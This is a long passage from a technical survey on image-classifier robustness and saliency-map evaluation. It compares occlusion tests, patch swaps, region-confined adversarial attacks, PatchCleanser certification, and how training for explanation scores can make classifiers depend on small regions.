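Fix the size, shape and filler of a cover, and let $P$ be the set of positions it can take. Let $c_{i,p}$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $i$ correctly with the cover at position $p$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ images, the average and worst-case accuracies are

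$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}c_{i,p},\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{p\in P}c_{i,p}.$$

The average describes a smear of dirt that lands anywhere. The worst case describes a person who chooses where to put a sticker.

The two can be very far apart, as the goldfish classifiers show. On the 14 by 14 grid, a cover of 2 by 2 patches has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. Classifier A fails if the cover touches its block of four patches, which happens at 3 × 3 = 9 positions. If the goldfish fills a block of 5 by 8 patches, the cover touches it at 6 × 9 = 54 positions, and C fails at all of them. (Both blocks lie away from the edge.) B loses at most four of its 40 patches and never fails. Over many photographs like this one, the results would be:

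| Classifier | Positions that change the label | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 169 (5.3%) | 94.7% | 0% |
| B | 0 of 169 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 54 of 169 (32%) | 68.0% | 0% |

On the average test, A looks almost as good as B. Trying a few random positions per image and counting the images with at least one failure is better, but ten positions would reveal a failure by A on only 42% of the images. Reaching 95% takes 55 positions, and trying all 169 takes only about three times as much computation as that.

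Enlarging the cover until the worst-case accuracy drops also helps. A and C fail when the cover is a single patch. A 7 by 7 cover hides at most 35 of B's patches and leaves at least five visible, so B does not fail until the cover measures 8 by 8, a third of the image.

Traffic signs are a real example, because the digits in the middle are often the only difference between two classes. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on German signs from 43 classes. They covered about 8% of each image with a black square at one of 36 positions. The error was about 3% when the square was at the border, but between 50% and 59% when it was at one of the four central positions.

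As with a covered polyp, part of this loss is unavoidable, but the network returns a speed limit anyway.

### What the cover is made of

Covering the same amount of a picture can harm a classifier's performance to very different degrees, depending on which parts are covered. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP on pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle. CLIP is a family of models that match images with text descriptions, so they can classify pictures without training on the specific classes. The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each picture in grey, in steps of 5%, using five patterns: fine snow, streaks of rain, a blackout that slides in from the left, six vertical bars, and random cells of a grid.

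They summarised each accuracy curve by its area, divided by the accuracy $A_0$ on the uncovered pictures. With 20 steps, this is

$$\mathrm{NAUC}=\frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2},$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$. The curve looks like a deletion curve, but it records correct labels instead of the probability of one class, no map chooses the pixels, and a high value is good.

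One model with 81.0% accuracy on uncovered pictures had an NAUC of 60.4% with snow and 62.2% with rain, but 76.7% with grid cells, 78.8% with the sliding blackout and 81.1% with bars. With about 80% of the picture covered, bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.2.

Part of the reason may be that scattered covers reach more places. Four single patches placed at random on the goldfish photograph have an 8.0% chance of changing A's label and a 60% chance of changing C's, compared with 5.3% and 32% for one 2 by 2 cover of the same area. But the grid cells are also scattered and did far less damage than snow, so the fineness of the pattern seems to matter too. Specks one to three pixels wide disturb the texture everywhere and leave few areas intact.

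The type of network matters most with the fine patterns. A convolutional CLIP model and a transformer with 16-pixel patches both had 34.8% accuracy on uncovered pictures. Their NAUCs were close with the sliding blackout (72.2% and 74.8%) but far apart with snow (38.2% and 60.0%). A robustness ranking based only on large compact covers would not have shown most of this difference.

Dividing by the starting accuracy can mislead. Training only a new final layer on the vehicles raised one model's accuracy from 55.6% to 84.0% and lowered its NAUC for snow from 54.0% to 36.0%, which looks like a large loss of robustness. But the average accuracy over all amounts of snow, which is the NAUC multiplied by the starting accuracy, was 30% both before and after. The retrained model is better on clear pictures and worse in moderate snow (43.1% against 49.1% with 30% of the picture covered). A classifier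 that guesses at random would have a perfect NAUC, because covering the picture can't lower its accuracy. The score should therefore always be reported with the unnormalised curve. van Woerden and colleagues also ran each evaluation only once, on a small private data set, so small differences mean little.

All these covers were grey, but real obstructions have textures. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) covered photographs of 196 types of car with irregular shapes filled with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. In a network trained only on uncovered cars, vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey or smoke did. The network's saliency maps stayed on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but often moved to the cover itself when it was vegetation or rubble. A cover can therefore lower accuracy both by hiding evidence and by adding a distraction, and a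 test with grey squares mainly measures the effect of hiding evidence.

Their remedy supports this explanation. A detector finds whatever looks foreign to the car and paints it grey, and the system then picks a network trained with about that amount of grey. This improved the area under the accuracy curve by 18.5 points over a network trained on cars covered with vegetation, and by 23.7 points over one trained on uncovered cars. The choice of network contributes to these gains, so they don't measure distraction alone. The detector also got worse at separating vegetation from car as more of the picture was covered. Its score, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, fell from 95.6% with a fifth of the picture covered to 66.8% with four fifths covered.

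A practical way to test a classifier that depends on a small patch is to find the position where a plain cover hurts its performance most, then repeat the test there with the materials likely to occur in use.

### Covering the region the model uses most

Trying every position takes a lot of computation, but for some models it is possible to tell where to start. ProtoPNet and PIPNet compare small patches of an image with learned examples, such as a typical headlight, and base the label on the matches. PCMNet, introduced in *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), uses larger regions of varying shape and groups them into "concepts". *Beyond Patches* located the centre of each model's most active concept on the clean image and placed a rectangle over it, covering 10%, 20% or 30% of the image.

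PCMNet's accuracy stayed fairly stable with the smaller covers and then declined gradually, while ProtoPNet and PIPNet lost accuracy more steeply. Alehdaghi and colleagues attribute this to PCMNet's ability to use other parts of the object, whereas the other two models depend on small local patterns. One would expect this result if dependence on small patches makes a model fragile. But PCMNet was also trained on images with randomly erased areas, which can by itself reduce sensitivity to covers. Covers of the same size in random places would be a useful control.

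A second experiment deleted concepts inside the models instead of covering pixels. On photographs of cars, deleting the most important concept caused a drop of 59.3 points in PCMNet, about 10 in PIPNet and 9.3 in ProtoPNet. The paper treats a large drop as a sign of a faithful explanation. By this measure PCMNet depends most on its top concept, yet it was the most robust to covered pixels, so deleting a concept inside a model is a poor substitute for covering parts of the image. Perhaps a cover over the centre of a large region leaves enough of the region visible to activate the concept.

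The same score also rises when a model has fewer parts. When the top concept was deleted, PCMNet fell 80.0 points on cars with four parts and 55.1 with nine. Alehdaghi and colleagues say that the model with fewer parts bases its decisions on fewer, more influential concepts. The drop they count as faithfulness therefore grows as the evidence becomes more concentrated, although they didn't repeat the occlusion test for each number of parts.

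A model can also pass this test because the evidence it uses lies outside the covered region. In a transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so the evidence that a model assigns to one part may come from another. *Keeping Parts Honest* replaced the pixels of individual parts with the mean colour and found that a transformer version of ProtoPNet still assigned those parts 83.7% of their original evidence. Failing the test does prove that the covered region was necessary with that filler.

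### Moving a patch into another image

Covering a region tests whether a classifier can recognize the image without it. Pasting the region into an image of another class tests whether it can outweigh the rest of that image, as happened when adding the copyright tag to a picture of a sports car made the classifier label it a horse.

This test can find a weakness that covering parts of the image misses. Redundant evidence makes B the most robust goldfish classifier when someone hides parts of the fish, but it also gives someone who can add things to the picture more patches to choose from. Any four of B's 40 patches are enough for the label. If they also outweigh the evidence for a street sign, pasting four of them onto the sign would make B call it a goldfish. A has the same weakness with one particular block, while C would need the whole fish pasted in.

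*Keeping Parts Honest* reports swaps of this kind in IsoPartFormer, a transformer that divides an object into up to six parts and processes them separately. It predicts a class by adding up evidence from single parts and pairs of parts. The researchers replaced one part, such as a bird's wing, with the same part from an image of another class. The model kept its original label after 81.8% of the swaps on birds, 81.2% on cars and 91.3% on pets, but only 48.7% on a set of 20 everyday object classes.

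In a smaller test on 60 birds, the new part came from the species that the model ranked second. Swapping a single part changed the prediction to that species in 14% of cases, and in 60% of cases when the part was the breast and belly. Removing a part changed the prediction in 2% of cases, so conflicting evidence changed it much more often than missing evidence did.

Here too, the worst case is much worse than the average. The average over all swaps was 14%, but when the researchers started with the part that contributed most to the prediction, one swap was enough for 37 of the 60 birds, or 62%.

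The paper also compares IsoPartFormer, which keeps the parts separate, with a version that lets them exchange information through full attention. On birds, IsoPartFormer's explanations did better on a deletion test: ordering the parts by their claimed contribution improved the deletion curve over a random order by 9.2 points, compared with 3.4 points for the full-attention version. But swapping in a part from another bird changed IsoPartFormer's prediction to that bird's label in 17.2% of cases, compared with 5.7% with full attention, where the surrounding parts usually kept the new part consistent with the original species.

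Of two closely matched models, the one with the better deletion result was about three times as easy to redirect. The evidence is limited because these parts are much larger than a sticker and the experiment swapped the model's internal representations of the patches, not their pixels. A test for a camera system would paste pixels. It would also paste an equally large piece of background from the donor image to check that the seams alone don't change the label.

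### Adversarial changes inside and outside a region

Attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image measure adversarial robustness, and they fooled the ordinary networks in Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison almost every time. Testing whether a classifier depends on a small region requires an attack confined to a small region.

Hsieh and colleagues test saliency maps by changing only the pixels in a set $S$. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the size of the smallest such change that alters the classifier's label. If $S$ contains the pixels that a good map ranks highest, $\varepsilon_S$ should be small. Hsieh and colleagues also calculate the value for all the other pixels, $\bar S$, where it should be large because those pixels matter little.

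A linear model shows what we learn from the two numbers. Suppose the original class leads by 10 and the lead is linear in the pixels, with weights $w$. The shortest change to the pixels in $S$ that removes the lead has length $10/\lVert w_S\rVert$, where $w_S$ contains the weights in $S$. Compare two models with the same weight norm, $\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{17}$, and let $S$ be a block with 2% of the pixels. In the concentrated model, $\lVert w_S\rVert=4$ for the block and $\lVert w_{\bar S}\rVert=1$ for the remaining pixels. In the other model, all pixels have equal weight.

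| Where the change may go | Concentrated model | Evenly spread model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Inside the block | 2.50 | 17.1 |
| Outside the block | 10.0 | 2.45 |

The two models are equally robust to an attack on the whole image. But an attacker who controls only the block can change the first model's label almost as easily as one who controls the whole image. Comparing attacks inside and outside the block shows how concentrated the evidence is, while attacking the whole image measures the model's overall robustness.

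These measures are related to insertion and deletion because replacing pixels with a baseline $b$ is one possible change to the image. If deleting $S$ changes the label, then $\varepsilon_S$ is at most $\lVert(x-b)_S\rVert$, the size of the replacement. If $\varepsilon_{\bar S}$ is larger than $\lVert(x-b)_{\bar S}\rVert$, then the classifier keeps its label when the baseline replaces everything outside $S$. Hsieh and colleagues prefer adversarial changes partly because a baseline barely changes pixels that already resemble it, as when black pixels cover a black dog.

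The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same network. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Hsieh and colleagues ranked pixels with SHAP, which averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of other pixels. SHAP had the best deletion result of nine rankings, with an area of 143 (not on the usual scale from 0 to 1) compared with 315 for a random order. But for adversarial changes confined to the top-ranked pixels, its area was 60.0, slightly worse than the random order's 56.1. Replacing the pixels SHAP ranked highest lowered the score fastest, but altering the label through those pixels took slightly larger changes than through randomly ranked ones.

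The method requires access to the network's gradients and a lot of computation. Hsieh and colleagues ran a 100-step attack in each round of a binary search for the smallest successful change, and repeated the search for nine sizes of $S$. If each search takes ten rounds, one ranking takes 9,000 steps per image, and the complement takes another 9,000. The result is only an upper bound on the smallest successful change, and they found verification too slow and often too loose to provide useful lower bounds.

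### Certifying predictions against a patch

An adversarial patch, like a real sticker, doesn't have to be faint. It can contain any pixels within a small area. Saxena and colleagues optimised such patches for individual traffic signs. The patches, each covering 2.4% of the image at a random position, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 99.2% to 76.6%. An attacker who also chose the position could do more damage. Even many failed attacks would not prove that a sign is safe.

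Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, obtain such a proof by covering the image twice. They begin with a set of square masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart, the masks must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. The defended classifier then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask alone and record the label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
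2. If they don't agree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

A test image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. This guarantees that no patch of the assumed size can make the defended classifier mislabel that image.

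The proof relies on at least one mask hiding the entire patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean image, so its label is correct and the masks can't all give the same wrong label in step 1. A wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes step 2, since adding any second mask gives the same result as putting both masks on the clean image. The procedure then ends before step 3.

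The certification check is a demanding occlusion test. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image and 36 masks, each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of the photographs with a vision transformer, meaning that it labelled them correctly under every pair of these masks. Saxena and colleagues certified only 4.8% of traffic signs with a ResNet-50, even though it is far more accurate on clean images than the transformer and its masks were only slightly larger relative to the image. With their smaller network, they certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

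The defence slightly lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on the signs under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the masks hid the digits. After training on images with pairs of masks, the same type of network was certified on 60.0% of the signs, so most of the failures were avoidable.

No set of masks can certify classifiers A or C, even against a patch the size of one grid cell, because at least one mask has to hide a cell they need. B can be certified against patches of up to 4 by 4 cells, since two masks of that size hide at most 32 of its 40 cells. Certification fails at 5 by 5 because two masks can hide the whole goldfish. Yet B withstands any single plain cover of up to 7 by 7 cells, so an image that fails certification isn't necessarily vulnerable.

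The guarantee applies to the classifier together with the masking procedure, so a patch may still fool the network alone on a certified image. Certification requires the correct label, so it can be used to estimate how many images are safe but not to certify a new photograph whose label is unknown. The size and shape of the patch must also stay within limits set in advance. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, allowing any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, instead of only squares, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

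Certifying an image with 36 masks takes up to 666 runs of the network, one for each pair of masks and one for each mask alone. In use, the procedure needs 36 runs if they all give the same label and more otherwise. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Later methods relax some of these limits. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so the computation grows with the number of masks instead of its square, and it reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher. *MRCert* (2026) certifies images that already contain a patch when they reach the classifier.

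### Reading the results together

The table below assumes that all measurements use the same images and filler, and that the deletion score adjusts for differences in starting confidence. A region counts as small if it is no larger in area than the cover in the worst-case test.

| Deletion score | Smallest necessary region found | Worst-case occlusion accuracy | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
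| Low | Small | Low | The classifier depends on a small region and the map found it, as with A and C. The size of the smallest sufficient region tells those two apart. |
| High | Small | Low | The map missed the region. The classifier is fragile despite its slow deletion curve. |
| Low or high | Small | High | The region is probably thin or scattered, so no compact cover hides all of it, or the cover moved in steps that were too large. Try scattered covers and smaller steps. |
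| Low or high | Large, or none | Low | The search missed something, because any cover that changes the label is itself a necessary region for that filler. Repeat with other fillers to see whether the cover hides evidence or adds a distraction. |
| Low | Large, or none | High | The class lost probability early but stayed ahead of the others. The classifier loses confidence easily, but its label withstands these covers. |
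| High | Large, or none | High | The classifier probably has redundant evidence, as B does. It withstands covers of this size and filler, but larger covers, pasted patches and adversarial changes need their own tests. |

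## What happens when models are trained or chosen for these scores

Insertion and deletion scores can be raised by improving the saliency map or by changing the classifier. Improving only the saliency map does not affect the classifier's robustness. Training the classifier to score better may make it less robust, because redundant evidence worsens the deletion score. The training may therefore remove the redundancy that protects the classifier when a sticker covers a region it relies on.

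### Training only the map

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce maps for a classifier whose weights stay frozen. The scores depend only on the ranking of the pixels, and a ranking has no useful gradient, because a small change in one pixel's value usually leaves the order unchanged. The paper therefore uses a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly inside the top ten and partly outside. The second network learns to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score.

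They tested the maps on a vision transformer with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred fillers:

| Maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 |
| TIS, which removes sets of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 |
| Learned maps | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| Learned maps, adjusted to each image in three steps | 0.122 | 0.649 |

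Every row uses the same classifier, so only our knowledge of it has improved. Doubling the deletion score, as before, gives an upper limit on how much of the image must be covered to bring the class probability below one half. On average, this limit is 57% with the Grad-CAM maps and 24% with the adjusted maps.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising single pixels could exploit weaknesses specific to the classifier's architecture, which would make the deletion test more like an adversarial attack. They instead rank square regions between 8 and 32 pixels wide, vary the grid at random, and penalise isolated peaks. They also explain that their training favours compact maps, because the curve changes steeply at the start only if the first few regions are the important ones. A compact map from this method is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses a compact region.

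### Training the classifier

Yoshikawa and Iwata change the classifier itself. Their method, ID-ExpO, starts with a trained network and makes a map $\phi$ for each training image with a standard method such as LIME or Grad-CAM. It then adjusts the network's weights to minimise

$$-\log f_y(x)+\lambda_1\Omega_{\mathrm{Ins}}+\lambda_2\Omega_{\mathrm{Del}}+\lambda_3\lVert\phi\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the last keeps the saliency values from growing without limit. With $x^{+s}$ for the image that shows only the $s$ highest-ranked pixels and $x^{-s}$ for the image without them, the other two terms are

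$$\Omega_{\mathrm{Ins}}=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f_y(x^{+s}),\qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{Del}}=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{f_y(x)}{f_y(x^{-s})}.$$

$S$ is 30% or 50% of the pixels, and soft masks let gradients pass through the ranking.

The insertion term is the ordinary loss applied to images with most pixels masked. Minimising it teaches the network to recognise the class from a few top-ranked pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata compare this to training on randomly masked images, which makes a network less sensitive to the artificial look of the filler. Minimising the insertion term should also help the network recognise the class when only lower-ranked pixels are covered.

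The deletion term has the opposite effect on covers that hit them. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{Del}}=-\log f_y(x)+\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log f_y(x^{-s}),$$

and the sum on the right gets smaller as the network loses confidence without its top-ranked pixels. Suppose a photograph shows two identical street signs and the map ranks one of them first. The deletion term rewards the network for no longer recognising the class when that sign is gone, although the other is in plain view. Training a network to withstand covers would use the same sum with a minus sign in front.

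We can work out the two terms for the goldfish classifiers, with hard masks and $S=98$, half of the 196 patches:

| Classifier | Insertion term | Deletion term | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, needs one block of 4 patches | 0.14 | −2.94 | −2.80 |
| B, needs any 4 of 40 patches | 0.14 | −1.86 | −1.72 |
| C, needs all 40 patches | 1.22 | −2.94 | −1.72 |

A has the lowest sum, and B, despite its redundancy, only ties with C. Yoshikawa and Iwata gave the two terms equal weights and tried values from 0.001 to 0.1. With a weight of 0.1, A's weighted sum is 0.11 lower than B's, a difference about twice the ordinary loss on this photograph ($-\log 0.95\approx 0.05$). The ordinary loss is the same for all three classifiers, so it does nothing to preserve B's redundancy.

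*ReaMIL* (2026) trains a classifier of microscope slides with similar terms. A selector picks patches from each slide, and the loss penalises the number it picks. Other terms require high confidence from the selected patches alone, favour patches that lie next to each other, and penalise the probability $p_y$ that remains for the true class without them, whenever it exceeds a limit $\beta$:

$$\max(p_y-\beta,\,0).$$

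If a slide contains two tumours, the system can satisfy this last term by selecting both or by learning to ignore one, and the penalty on the number of patches favours ignoring one. But on a slide with a single small tumour, the same loss rewards the right behaviour, because no evidence should remain once the tumour is covered.

### Better maps or more fragile classifiers

Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and checked 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images with Grad-CAM. Fine-tuning with ID-ExpO improved both the insertion and deletion scores for 57.8% of the images and worsened both for 6.9%. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss alone improved both for 34.6% and worsened both for 11.1%, so some of the improvement comes from more training. Average scores also improved with LIME on both CIFAR-10 and a second data set, STL-10, but not with Grad-CAM on STL-10.

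Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly when $S$ was half of the pixels and the researchers favoured accurate models. It dropped more clearly when $S$ was 30% of the pixels. The researchers explain that requiring the network to predict from 30% of the image was too demanding.

The ID-ExpO paper argues, with two good reasons, that the maps really did become more faithful. First, a network disturbed by any masked pixel can get undeservedly good scores, but ID-ExpO trains the network to tolerate masks and still achieves better scores. Second, the maps also improved on sensitivity-n, a test that was not part of the training. It masks $n$ random regions, here four, and checks whether their total saliency correlates with the fall in confidence. ID-ExpO improved this correlation on both data sets, while two earlier methods of training networks to be explainable did not.

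This is decent evidence that the maps fit the fine-tuned networks better. But the fit can improve either because the maps got better or because the network became easier to describe, and sensitivity-n doesn't distinguish between the two. Masking any four patches doesn't change B's output, so there is no fall in confidence for the saliency values to correlate with. A's output falls whenever a mask overlaps its block, so a faithful map of A gets a positive correlation. Training that turned B into A would therefore also improve the sensitivity-n result.

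Yoshikawa and Iwata also scored an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM, its insertion score was 0.282 and its deletion score was 0.433, and they conclude that ID-ExpO improves faithfulness more than adversarial training does. The comparison is hard to interpret because the architectures differ and adversarial training tends to lower confidence, which lowers insertion scores. The scores also depend on the explanation method. With LIME, the same network scored 0.456 on insertion and 0.222 on deletion.

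Neither the paper nor its appendices measure accuracy under adversarial attack or under covers placed without a map, so a loss of robustness is only a prediction from the loss function. The insertion term should help when a cover misses the top-ranked region, and the deletion term should hurt when a cover hits it. Average accuracy over random positions could therefore stay the same or even rise while worst-case accuracy falls.

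One extra experiment could test this by measuring both accuracies before and after fine-tuning, with ordinary fine-tuning as a control, and repeating the test with each term on its own. The prediction could well fail, because fine-tuning used low learning rates and at most 50 passes through the data. That may have been enough to align Grad-CAM with the evidence the network already used, but not to remove its redundancy.

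### Choosing a model by its scores

Selection can favour concentrated evidence even when training doesn't. Yoshikawa and Iwata choose their settings, and decide when to stop training, by the value of

$$2\,\mathrm{Acc}+\mathrm{Ins}+1-\mathrm{Del}$$

on validation images. Over the first 98 patches, A and B have the same insertion score, but A's deletion score is 0.050 and B's is 0.381. If all the images were like the goldfish photograph, this rule would choose A unless B were at least 16.5 percentage points more accurate.

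*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* proposes a measure that rewards small regions outright, the Compact Activation Score:

$$\xi=C\times\frac{P_T}{P_A},$$

where $C$ is roughly the share of the class activation that falls in the highlighted region, $P_T$ is the number of cells in the network's feature map, and $P_A$ is the number of highlighted cells. Highlighting half as many cells with the same share of the activation doubles the score.

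The paper uses the score to compare maps of the same network, where a compact map may be easier to read. If someone used it to compare classifiers, and the highlighted patches held all the activation, A would score $196/4=49$ while B and C would each score 4.9. The score can also rank maps differently from the tests that alter the image. On bird photographs with a VGG network, the paper's maps scored 8.96 and a rival method's, FG-CAM's, scored 6.45. The paper's more compact maps did better on deletion (9.9% against 14.2%) but worse on insertion (34.3% against 39.3%).

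Another option is to choose the model whose maps highlight the right object. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain scans covering three types of tumour. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained so that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its map in the same way.

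| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point of the map inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, a region-removal test (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the maps improved. The worse deletion score could mean that the maps were less accurate or that the network had more backup evidence. The differences are also small compared with the variation between test sets, and each network had only one random seed. For meningioma tumours, the changes went the other way, with insertion worsening from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improving from 0.69 to 0.41.

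Akter and colleagues add that earlier researchers could predict the tumour type in this data set from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Both networks classified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, although the highest point of the map was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of those scans. Covering the tumours would test more directly whether the networks need them.

### Sparse maps from adversarial training

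Adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser and networks harder to attack, so it looks like a counterexample to the idea that concentrated evidence makes a classifier fragile. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi measured both effects in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have the same saliency and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it.

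| Data set | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 |
| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| ImageNette | adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 |

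A linear model shows why the maps become sparse. If the score is $w\cdot x$, an attack that may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Training against such attacks therefore penalises $\sum_i|w_i|$, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, and this penalty tends to push many weights to zero.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a close variant of adversarial training, in networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The proof lets the amount of data and the width of the network grow while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink together. In this limit, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average $\ell_1$ norm of its gradients plus a measure of its complexity. The proof doesn't extend to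 deep networks.

The experiments include deep networks, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, and the gradients became sparser in both. Training against attacks limited by their total length, instead of by the change to each pixel, did not make the gradients sparser on a scale-independent measure, which fits the explanation.

But a classifier can have a sparse gradient map without needing any one small region. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while covering the pixel is a large change. Suppose a classifier rates each of the goldfish's 40 patches and uses only the highest rating as its score. If the two highest ratings are 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient is zero outside the top patch, because tiny changes elsewhere don't affect the score. Yet covering the top patch lowers the score only to 0.99.

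Now suppose that another classifier multiplies the 40 ratings, and that all of them are 1. Its gradient is equally large in all 40 patches, so its map is much less sparse than the previous classifier's. But it is also less robust, because covering any one patch reduces that patch's rating to 0 and brings the whole score to 0.

So a sparse map doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee that it can withstand having part of the image covered. Like the two linear models compared earlier, two classifiers can be equally robust to attacks on the whole image even though one depends far more on a small block. The $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for a weight of 1 on a single pixel as for a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 pixels.

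If that single pixel were slightly brighter than the rest, the penalty would even favour relying on it alone. This tendency may be weaker in practice, because the noise in real pixels is a reason to average over many of them.

The experiments give little sign that adversarial training helps against missing pixels. When Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, the average drop in performance was larger after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (0.49 against 0.42) and ImageNette (0.40 against 0.33), and almost the same on Fashion-MNIST. They interpret this as evidence that the attributions are faithful, and they may be right, but the networks clearly hadn't learned to do without those pixels. Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could still classify images confidently from sparse pixels that meant nothing to a person.

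### Training classifiers to withstand covers

The remedies shown directly to improve worst-case occlusion accuracy train the classifier on images with important regions covered. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes Greedy Cutout, which trains on the masks that harm the classifier most. This raised certified accuracy under PatchCleanser, the defence that masks an image twice, on several data sets and architectures. The gain was larger than with random masks, masks guided by Grad-CAM or masks taken from the certification procedure. Certified accuracy is a worst-case occlusion accuracy, at least for pairs of masks with the size and filler that PatchCleanser uses. Finding the harmful masks requires extra computation during training.

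Saxena and colleagues avoid the search because they know where the digits on a traffic sign are. They train on images covered by two of the defence's 36 masks. They draw one of the two from the 16 central masks half of the time and from all 36 otherwise, so it is central in 72% of pairs, instead of the 44% that uniform sampling would give. They also leave some images uncovered and vary the brightness. This training raised their ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. It wouldn't transfer directly to photographs where the decisive region can be anywhere.

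Random masking takes less computation, but it does less to stop a network from depending on a small region. A randomly placed cover of 2 by 2 patches overlaps A's block at only 5.3% of positions, so A would make few extra mistakes in training. *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification* (2022) describes a 2017 method by Singh and Lee that hides random patches so that the network has to use more varied evidence.

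Gijzen and colleagues found that a network trained with a certain amount of the object masked works best when about that much is masked in use. Switching between several such networks beat any single network, including those trained on a broad range of masking, but it requires training and storing them all. Their results are averages over amounts of masking and don't measure performance when the mask is in the worst position.

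Carter and colleagues recommend input dropout and ensembles. Their input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero, both in training and in use. Their ensembles average the logits of several networks that started from different random weights. The table gives accuracy with and without each remedy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, on CIFAR-10.1 (newer, similar photographs) and on CIFAR-10-C (which adds noise, blur and other corruptions).

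| Network and remedy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, dropout | 92.5% → 91.0% | 84.0% → 81.9% | 69.4% → 75.5% |
| ResNet18, dropout | 95.2% → 94.2% | 88.9% → 86.3% | 75.1% → 80.4% |
| VGG16, dropout | 93.7% → 91.1% | 86.2% → 81.0% | 74.1% → 80.4% |
| ResNet18, ensemble of five | 95.2% → 96.1% | 88.9% → 90.3% | 75.1% → 77.0% |

Dropout considerably improves accuracy on corrupted images but lowers it by up to five points on new clean ones. The ensemble is better on all three sets but takes five times as much computation. Both methods also enlarged the sufficient regions, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the networks rely less on meaningless pixels.

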